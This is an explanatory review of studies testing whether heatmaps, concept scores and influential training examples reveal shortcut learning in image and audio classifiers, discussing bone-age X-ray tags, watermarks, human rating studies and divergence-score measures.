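| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
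| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In the first row, where the image has the tag, all four methods produced maps moderately or highly similar to the ideal one, which is encouraging. The results for stripes were similar.

The fourth row makes these results much less encouraging. Adding the tag changed the answers of the models in this row less than one time in ten, yet their heatmaps also resembled a map of the tag alone. With the gradient, the similarity was 0.65 for models that relied on the tag and 0.56 for models that did not. On dog breeds, it was higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). Across all tasks and methods, the normal models' similarity to the ideal map stayed above 0.4. A developer usually has one model and one set of heatmaps, so a highlighted tag would be weak evidence that the model relies on it if the tag is highlighted nearly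 as much in a model that does not.

Clark and colleagues found the same thing in 2026 with a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. Across the five attribution methods they tested, the importance given to the watermarked area depended heavily on whether the watermark was in the picture, and hardly at all on whether it had been informative in training.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods they were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, so the two models' heatmaps looked rather different. Only Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both models. Adebayo and colleagues still take the figures to mean that heatmaps do not reveal a shortcut when the developer has only images without the signal.

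The conclusion could still be right, because a developer has no normal version of the model to compare it with, and two maps can differ a good deal without either looking wrong. But the measure does not show that the heatmaps of shortcut models are free of traces of the shortcut. Two normal models that started from different random weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and one would need to know how different to interpret the 0.37.

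With the blur, even the known-signal measure was poor, ranging from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. On bone age, the shortcut model's maps looked more like the normal model's maps than like the right answer. This may be unsurprising, since a blur has no outline and spreads over the whole background. The exact size of the failure is uncertain because the paper's appendix also lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on bone age, without explaining the difference.

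### Concepts and training examples

For TCAV, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors use to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones. Adebayo and colleagues then scored these clinical concepts alongside the planted signals. When they tested the tag or the stripes directly, TCAV detected the shortcut models without raising false alarms for the normal ones. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it.

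They also compared the scores for the clinical concepts alone, such as wrists and finger joints, as a developer who had never thought of the tag would have to do. A statistical test found no significant difference between the shortcut models, which relied heavily on the tag, and the normal ones, though with so few concepts it could easily have missed a modest difference.

One way around this would be to generate the concepts automatically, as a method called ACE does by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segments would capture the signals they had planted. Segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

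When the test image had the planted signal, the shortcut model's influence ranking included more training images with the signal, which would help someone who was looking for it. But a common check on such rankings counts how many of the top training images share the test image's class. In training, the tag appeared only in pre-puberty images, so a model that relies on the tag tends to link tagged pre-puberty images to one another and does better on this check. A developer who used the check without knowing about the tag would trust the worse model more.

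### The blinded study

To see what people made of the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants and gave them a dog-breed classifier to assess. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blinded. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, as a control, only the model's predictions. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend the model for deployment. These are the median ratings, with an asterisk for conditions that the paper marks as statistically significant:

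| Explanation | Blinded: normal model | Blinded: shortcut model | Informed: normal model | Informed: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the blinded participants to reject the shortcut model conclusively. Their median rating for it was 3, the middle of the scale, with every method. Among the informed participants, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

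These results are the main reason for doubting that explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. The blinded participants who saw only predictions rated both the shortcut model and the normal model at 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model at 3 and the normal model at 4. These explanations moved ratings in the right direction by about a point, but left participants undecided. Influential examples lowered both models' ratings equally, so they didn't help participants tell the models apart.

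TCAV's success among the informed participants also looks less special, because their median ratings were 3 for the normal model and 2 for the shortcut model, the same one-point gap as in the blinded group. Being told about possible shortcuts seems to have lowered both ratings, which took the shortcut model below the middle of the scale but also made participants view the normal model less favourably. For SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the means might show a somewhat different pattern.

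Thirty participants described themselves as machine learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. Professionals who inspect heatmaps every week could do better, as could radiologists, who would know that a tag on an X-ray has nothing to do with bone age. On the other hand, the participants knew they were assessing reliability, which should have made them more alert than someone skimming heatmaps before a deadline.

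Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none does not show whether an effect comes from the explanation's content or merely from its presence. Fel addressed this in experiments that asked people to predict a classifier's decisions. The first used a classifier deliberately biased to tell huskies from wolves by the wrong cue. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the picture, computed without reference to the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier than having no explanation at all. This is worrying given the false-alarm results, because a heatmap that highlights a conspicuous tag for every model is not very different from a map of striking regions.

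More recent evidence from people is closer to the informed condition. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 818 non-experts looked at explanations of models that approve or refuse loans. The easier an explanation was to understand, the more bias people perceived in a biased model and the less they trusted it. Changing only the design of the display produced this effect.

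That is a better result for explanations than anything in the blinded study, but the task was different. The inputs were named attributes of a person, such as age, and the questionnaire asked directly whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors". Participants therefore knew what sort of problem to look for and could find it named on the chart. Kaufman and colleagues also found that some changes to the display made people perceive less bias and trust the model more, even though the model was just as biased as before.

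### When a random explanation scores like an ideal one

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the way the earlier 2022 study scored explanations. They tested the three measures on artificial explanations of known quality. The task was to tell hearts from ovals in simple drawings, with a vertical stripe as the planted shortcut.

Their ideal heatmap for a shortcut model highlighted the stripe, or the place where it would have been in images of the affected class. For a clean model, it highlighted the shape. They also made a noisy version of these heatmaps and a random version containing only noise. Any useful measure should give the random version a very poor score.

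| Heatmaps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

They score almost the same in the first three columns. The ideal heatmap even gets a false-alarm score of 0.990, which should mean it looks almost the same for both models, but it highlights the stripe for one and the shape for the other.

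The criticism is serious, but it may not fully apply to the earlier numbers. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated SSIM on pairs of random images and got a similarity below 0.00023, whereas the random heatmaps of Cardozo and colleagues scored 0.965 or more. A difference in scaling could explain the contradiction. SSIM contains small constants, set according to the expected range of brightness, that keep it stable on nearly flat images. If the values in a heatmap are tiny compared with that range, the constants dominate and any two maps score close to 1. If scaling is the explanation, the bone-age figures between 0.35 and 0.81 still carry some information, but an SSIM score isn't reliable unless we know how the maps were scaled.

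The problem was also largely confined to heatmaps. For influential examples, Cardozo and colleagues measured similarity differently, and the known-signal score fell from 1 for ideal explanations to 0 for random ones. They also objected that each kind of explanation needs its own similarity function. A score of 0.7 for heatmaps and a score of 0.6 for influential examples are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better at revealing shortcuts.

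### A classifier in place of the reader

Instead of a human reader, Cardozo and colleagues train a classifier that receives one explanation and decides whether it came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on models it has never seen. Since half the explanations come from each kind of model, guessing gives 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations from shortcut models and $Q$ the distribution from clean ones. The lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

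$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If shortcut models and clean models produce the same explanations, the loss is one full bit and the classifier might as well toss a coin. In practice, the trained classifiers were not good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy. A score well above 0.5 shows that the explanations differ. A score of 0.5 is less conclusive, because a better classifier might have found something.

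Even the ideal heatmap scored only 0.823, because a quarter of the test images came from the unaffected class and had no stripe. On those images, the ideal heatmaps of both models highlight the shape, so the classifier can only guess.

For the main experiments, they used two sets of computer-generated pictures: dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains rendered solids in coloured scenes. The planted artifacts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each.

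The explanations were Integrated Gradients heatmaps, influential training examples, and concepts extracted from the network's internal activity. The overall scores were as follows:

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Influential examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
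| Concepts | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

Each score is the classifier's accuracy on a single explanation of a single image, and all are above 0.5. On dSprites they range from about 0.71 to 0.89, and on 3dshapes the classifier identified the shortcut models from their heatmaps almost every time. A developer could have the classifier vote over thousands of explanations from the same model, which might improve accuracy, though its errors on the same model would probably be correlated.

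The oddest result is that, on 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps for images that had no artifact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues write that these heatmaps show a person no obvious sign that the model relies on a shortcut. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts even when people cannot see it.

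### What the classifier knew

The findings of the two 2022 studies are compatible, although their titles are nearly opposite. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who were given explanations did not conclusively reject shortcut models. Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained classifier could distinguish the explanations of shortcut models from those of clean ones. The weak similarity between heatmaps in the cause-for-concern test also suggests that explanations of the two kinds of model differ, even on images without the tag.

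The classifier had a large advantage over the human readers, however. It was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled by whether the model relied on the shortcut. Participants in the blinded study had no comparable training. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would do after practising on labelled examples from 140 models, and they might still see nothing in the 3dshapes heatmaps.

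The shortcut was also unknown only in a limited sense. Cardozo and colleagues scored each artifact separately, so a classifier trained on models with the square was tested on other models with the square. The classifier was not given the square's location, but its training examples were contaminated with the same artifact it had to detect. A harder test would train the classifier on squares and stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. Without such a result, the high scores do not show that a classifier could recognise a type of shortcut absent from its training examples.

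It is also unclear whether the classifier detects reliance on the shortcut itself. The shortcut models and clean models learned from different versions of the data, so they may differ in other ways. For example, if a shortcut makes the task easier, the network might be more confident and have larger or smaller gradients everywhere. The classifier could then separate the two groups by the overall scale of their heatmaps, which would explain its success on images unrelated to the artifact. This difference in scale would be a real effect of the training data, but it would not show where the shortcut is or what to remove.

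To train the classifier, a developer would also need clean models for the same task, and therefore training data without the shortcut. If they had such data and knew it was clean, they could use it to train the model they meant to deploy. They could plant artifacts in the existing data, but the "clean" group would still contain any shortcut that was already there. The score works well for its stated purpose of comparing explanation methods in the laboratory, but using it to detect unknown shortcuts requires models that somebody has already sorted into good and bad.

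### Later attempts at discovery

Research from 2025 and 2026 has done more to test parts of this picture than to repeat the blinded study. Delzer and Bender's large reproducibility study mostly concerns ways of repairing a model whose flaw is already known. They also re-tested SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method that separated out the tagged horses, by using it to sort images into groups without bias labels. They found that it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation, both of which are common in medical data. Adebayo and colleagues also left open whether their results would hold outside images, although other researchers had by then built a corresponding protocol for text classifiers.

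People's difficulty with heatmaps suggests giving them something easier to read. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use written descriptions of sound. Their method extracts the segments of a recording that explain a classifier's decision and has several audio-language models describe each segment. A large language model then lists the concepts that recur across the descriptions. They tested the method on recordings selected so that a spurious correlation was either present or absent. One shortcut it recovered was a classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause.

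This removes the main obstacle with TCAV, because nobody has to think of laughter beforehand. The reviewer reads a list of words gathered from many explanations instead of looking for the same faint pattern across dozens of plots. They still have to decide whether laughter is an acceptable cue for applause, and a shortcut that the audio-language models cannot describe, such as the faint hum of one microphone, might never appear on the list. But once "laughter" is on the list, the shortcut is known, and the developer can add laughter to other recordings and check whether the classifier predicts applause.

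## Image models: marks, diffuse cues and salient structure

In the bone-age experiments, heatmaps located a small, sharp-edged hospital tag far better than a blurred background. A missing mark may be even harder to detect. If every sick patient's X-ray has a tag, a network can learn that an empty corner means a healthy patient, and a correct heatmap would then have to highlight that empty corner.

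To compare such cues, experimenters have to know that the network uses the one they planted. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) revisited the earlier experiment with birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. A network they trained on those pictures was accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone. A heatmap that highlighted the dog could therefore be correct, although the earlier scoring had counted it as wrong. Cutting the dog out of the picture doesn't solve the problem, because a network could recognise the dog-shaped hole.

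### Forcing a network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues make everything else in the picture useless. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a step they call label reassignment. A classifier that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, with positive and negative equally likely. They then add the cue according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image with a positive label. If a network reaches 95% accuracy on new images, it must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label. A network that ignored the watermark would have about a 0.3% chance of labelling at least 120 of 200 test images correctly.

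Zhou and colleagues accept a highlighted pixel as correct if any version of the cue could have changed it, whether or not the cue is in that image. Suppose one species always has a watermark at the top edge and the other always has one at the bottom. A network could tell them apart by checking the top edge alone, so for a picture with the mark at the bottom, a correct heatmap would highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues then compute the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the accepted pixels.

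### Present marks and absent ones

The experiments used photographs of birds from pairs of easily confused species. Five kinds of cue were planted in the images: a watermark placed at random within a fixed rectangle, a vertical stripe of noisy pixels, a vertical stripe of shifted hue, a dimmed centre and a blurred periphery. With $r = 0.5$ and the cue added only to the positive class, 100 networks were trained, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. Those networks could have used little besides the cue, so a good heatmap should put nearly all of its attribution on the cue.

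None of the five methods did so consistently. A version of SHAP that estimates the scores from gradients did best. But when the cue covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of its attribution on the cue on average, where a map of random scores would put 40%. This share varied widely between kinds of cue, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't know what kind to expect.

The 69% is less bad than it sounds, because a pixel inside the cue still received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, and a reader might well notice the contrast. A sum over the whole image also counts faint noise that a reader would ignore.

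The methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. LIME is also limited because it can only hide existing watermarks, not add missing ones. A developer who looked only at negative predictions could therefore miss the shortcut, even though those predictions also depend on the watermark.

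They then varied how visible the cue was while keeping its area fixed. For watermarks, the font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave more attribution to larger watermarks, but the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. SHAP was therefore most useful for large watermarks, which a developer is most likely to spot without help.

Another test varied how much the networks needed the cue. As $r$ rises from 0.5 towards 1, the bird becomes informative again, and a network can use both the bird and the cue. For a nearly perfect classifier, the Shapley rule for dividing credit gives the cue a share of at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, for example, the bird alone allows at most 80% accuracy, so the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to the watermark did fall as $r$ rose, but even SHAP did not show this trend for the other four cues.

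### Hue, lens and sensor patterns

Many cues in photographs come from the camera or the light rather than from an object in the scene. Müller, Burgert and colleagues imitated four of them in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023): specks of dust, a slight shift in hue, a lens effect around the border, and the faint coloured pattern of a faulty sensor. In one task, a network sorted chest X-rays into three classes related to Covid-19. Its accuracy was 93.7% when the training data contained no shortcut. When the training data contained any one of the four, accuracy on images without the shortcut fell to between 34% and 36%, about what guessing would give.

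To find out whether heatmaps would reveal this, Müller and colleagues measured the distance between the maps of a shortcut network and those of a clean one on the same images. They also included a second clean network, trained in the same way as the first, which is the control that the cause-for-concern measure lacked. These are the average distances for the Covid-19 networks:

| Method | Second clean network | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
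|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

With hue and lens, a network that had learned almost nothing but the cue produced maps barely further from the clean network's maps than the second clean network's were. The extra distance is well within the spread that Müller and colleagues report. They conclude that explanation methods can indicate shortcuts, but their figures for these two cues give little support for that.

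The result for the sensor pattern is more surprising, because the pattern is almost invisible to people yet greatly changed the maps of three of the four methods. A cue that people can't see may therefore still leave a trace in an explanation, though a reader may not be able to interpret it. Medical images can also contain signs of a patient's race that experts cannot perceive. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites such cases as a reason to develop methods that do not depend on a person recognising the cue, such as those that compare heatmaps across a dataset.

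### Three artefacts on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) report a more favourable result in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. They added one of three artefacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with the disease, and to none of the images without it. The artefacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the machine can cause, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image.

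The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion as the training images, so networks trained on more contaminated data had a higher AUC, which almost reached 1 when all the images were contaminated.

Sun and colleagues applied five post-hoc explanation methods to an ordinary network: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called Gifsplanation. Their version of SHAP reruns the network with regions of the image hidden, unlike the gradient-based version that Zhou and colleagues used. They also trained Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces an attribution map for each disease and then predicts from those maps by logistic regression.

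Their first metric is confounder sensitivity. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the artefact changed and $T$ is the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution, it equals

$$\frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}.$$

A random map would score about 0.1. An artefact covering a fifth of the image could never score above 0.5, because $T$ is too small to contain it. Scores for artefacts of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. The second metric is the correlation between the explanations of an image with and without the artefact. If a network relies on the artefact, adding it should change the explanation, so the correlation should be low.

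For networks trained on contaminated data, SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the desired high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to size, since the regions SHAP hides can completely cover a small tag. Attri-Net had the best overall balance, and in the paper's example images it was the only method that showed the lines in a way a person could interpret.

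Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity scores whether or not the training data contained the artefact, so a developer who saw it highlight the tag would learn little about the network. The method had done no better in the bone-age experiments.

Sun and colleagues computed all these scores on at most 100 images per evaluation, and included an image only if adding or removing the artefact flipped the network's prediction. This ensures that the artefact mattered, but it leaves out images on which the artefact only made the network more confident. A developer could not select images this way without first adding or removing the artefact, which would already reveal that the network relied on it.

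The selection also complicates the comparison with clean networks. Sun and colleagues score a clean network only on images where the artefact changed its answer. Highlighting the artefact in those images is arguably correct, although they say an ideal method should have a sensitivity of zero when no training image had the artefact. The similar scores for Guided Backpropagation are still a bad sign, but they don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary images.

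### A watermark that the network had no reason to use

None of these experiments included a network that had often seen a mark in training when the mark was no help in predicting the class. Clark and colleagues trained such networks, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five sets of starting weights, and then tested them on all three kinds of data. These are the average AUCs:

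| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Watermark-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Watermark-free | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks' AUC hardly changed between tests.

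Clark and colleagues then generated heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average importance of a pixel in the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the area was no more important than average. If heatmaps reflect learned shortcuts, confounded networks should have much higher ratios than balanced ones. Their ratios should also be high on pictures without the watermark, because it was always in the same place and its absence there indicated a cat.

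Here are the averages for pictures of cats. (With the watermark present, the values for dogs were slightly lower.)

| Training data and test picture | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, watermark present | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced, watermark present | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Watermark-free, watermark present | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
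| Confounded, watermark absent | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

(Deconvolution is a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP is the gradient-based version of SHAP, and the last two columns are variants of LRP.)

Neither expectation held up well. With Integrated Gradients, a network with a shortcut scored 1.89, but one with no reason to use the watermark scored 1.72, and one that had never seen it scored 2.44. On pictures without the watermark, the confounded networks' maps gave the empty area little more than average importance, much as Zhou and colleagues found when marks were absent.

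Clark and colleagues summarised such differences with $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in importance that a factor accounts for. Across all three kinds of network, whether the picture contained the watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the training data had been confounded or balanced accounted for only 2% or 3%. The difference between confounded and balanced training data was statistically clear and in the expected direction for every method, but it would be of little use to someone with a single network, even though it reached 2.11 against 1.77 for LRP-αβ, the largest in the table.

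### Edges and brightness

Clark and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours. The filter does not use a network, so its output cannot reveal anything about one. For cats, the filter gave the watermark area a relative importance of 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Both values were close to those from several attribution methods.

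A bright watermark adds both edges and high pixel values, so that resemblance doesn't prove that the methods act as edge filters. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the colour code reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The edges were just as strong, and the networks' AUCs were almost the same. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area in all three training settings. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was there.

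For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the zero baseline partly explains this. A pale watermark's pixel values are far from zero in the usual encoding but close to zero in the reversed one. A different baseline would change the result, but a developer could hardly choose one to suit a watermark that nobody had noticed.

They also tested a cue that affected the whole picture. In a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these data reached an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with class. In a balanced version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter, and in a baseline version all the pictures had a similar range of lightness.

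Because the pictures were coded by hue, lightness and saturation, Clark and colleagues could measure how much of the attribution went to lightness. In the confounded data, dark pictures predicted animals as well as light pictures predicted vehicles, so a method that tracked the shortcut should have given lightness more importance in both. Instead, four of the five methods gave it more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Scores from the fifth method, deconvolution, rose slightly for both kinds of picture when the network had learned the shortcut and did not noticeably change otherwise.

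### How much of the earlier success survives

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly reflect properties of the test image and are largely independent of the network. They suggest that the copyright tag in the horse pictures may have stood out in the heatmap because it was conspicuous, and only happened to be a shortcut. This seriously challenges a common way of reading heatmaps, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

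Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which discards its sign. Suppose a watermark has 100 pixels, and in one network each contributes +1 to the score for "dog". In another network, half contribute +1 and half −1, so the watermark has no effect overall. The average absolute importance is 1 in both networks, although the signed totals are 100 and 0. Clark and colleagues wanted a measure that did not favour either class, which is reasonable, and many heatmaps also display magnitudes. But their results do not show whether adding up the signed scores over the watermark would have separated the networks better.

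The watermark also seems to have disturbed the predictions of the networks that had never seen one in training, perhaps by covering part of the animal or by looking unfamiliar. Their AUC was 0.90 on pictures without watermarks, 0.87 when half the pictures had one and 0.85 on the confounded test. If the watermark did disturb them, the high importance in the third row of the table partly reflects real reliance on it, even though these networks had learned no shortcut. The balanced networks may likewise have used the watermark as a suppressor. The reversed colours and the lightness study are better evidence for the role of image properties, because disturbance and suppression do not explain them as easily.

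The choice of methods also matters. All five compute their scores by passing signals backwards through the network or taking gradients. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or the version of SHAP that did well on the chest X-rays, both of which hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If hiding a bright tag leaves the output unchanged, these methods are unlikely to give it a high score just because it is conspicuous. They have other faults, such as the need to choose what replaces a hidden region.

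This difference could explain much of the apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation, which resembles the methods in the watermark study, did badly in both X-ray studies that tested it. SHAP's better results came from a version closer to an intervention test, on images where the artefact was known to be decisive. In the watermark study, the confounded networks still had an AUC of 0.86 without watermarks, so they relied on the animals too. The importance scores were also averaged over all the test pictures. A weaker shortcut should produce a smaller difference. But stronger reliance on a shortcut isn't enough to make gradient methods reliable, as the false alarms in the bone-age experiments showed. Nobody has yet settled the matter by testing the region-hiding version of SHAP on Clark and colleagues' balanced networks.

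Zhou and colleagues' best method was also Gradient SHAP, one of those that barely separated confounded from balanced networks. They did not test networks for which the watermark was present but uninformative, so some of the attribution to the watermark may have been due to its appearance. The higher scores for larger watermarks are consistent with this. However, SHAP's score for the watermark fell when the bird became more informative, and rose during training as the networks became more accurate. Appearance alone cannot explain those changes, because the watermark looked the same throughout.

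For the horse images, LRP highlighted the animal for the deep network and the copyright tag for the Fisher vector classifier. If the image alone determined the heatmap, the two maps should have looked alike. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers were of different kinds and LRP treats them differently, and Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Even so, the horse heatmap probably helped direct attention to the corner containing the tag.

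*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) supports both sides. The researchers trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. When they replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely (the average correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network), so the maps depended on what the network had learned. This is not a demanding test, though, because Grad-CAM uses that layer's weights directly in this kind of network.

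Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a map concentrated on the chest indicated a correct diagnosis. For positive findings by the convolutional network, this concentration separated correct from wrong answers no better than guessing at NIH (an AUC of 0.48) and Stanford (0.49), though the AUC reached 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the network's score and its decision threshold separated them better at all three sites. Adding the concentration measure to a detector that already used the network's confidence never improved the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse.

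Wrong diagnoses have many causes besides shortcuts, so these figures do not measure how well Grad-CAM detects hospital tags. But they are a reason not to trust a network just because its map looks plausible. A network that relied on chest tubes, for instance, could produce a map that highlights an area well inside the chest.

Concept methods can also assign importance to a concept that is present in the data but that the model doesn't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact. They then examined its internal activity on new images in which the artefact often accompanied melanoma. A linear probe (a simple model that predicts a concept from a layer's activity) assigned the artefact more importance as its correlation with melanoma increased, up to 12% of the total. Their own method, which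 accounts for the other concepts and the diagnosis, assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. However, this method needs concept labels, so it cannot find an artefact that nobody has labelled.

### From the test image to the training images

An attribution map of an image reveals little if the mark that explains the prediction is not in that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) looks for the mark in the training images instead. The method ranks training images by their influence on the prediction and shows which parts of them mattered.

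It starts by measuring how similarly two images would change the network if it trained on each of them. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, one for a training image and one for the test image. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert}.$$

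A positive score means that a small training step on the training image should reduce the loss on the test image, and a negative score means that the step should increase it. To explain $S$, the method computes its gradient with respect to the pixels of the training image, $\partial S / \partial x_{\text{train}}$. This gives a heatmap of the training image that is specific to one test image. For example, if a training image contains a dog and a person, the heatmap can highlight the dog for one test image and the person for another.

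To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an influential image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained a small image classifier on the result for one step. With 20% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The selected pixels did significantly better at every proportion tested from 10% to 60%. This is direct evidence that the maps find pixels that affect learning, though the test covers only one step of training.

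They then put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not in those of cows. The network learned to use the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, since the test picture had no square. The most influential training images were of sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square. A reader could therefore see the cue whose absence had caused the error.

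In a larger test with dogs, ships and cars, they added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training dogs. They then put the patch on pictures of ships and examined the training images that pushed the network most towards the wrong answer. As the patch became more common among the dogs, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and a larger share of the strongest attribution in the training images fell on the patch. That share may have risen partly simply because, at low rates, many of the selected training images probably had no patch to highlight.

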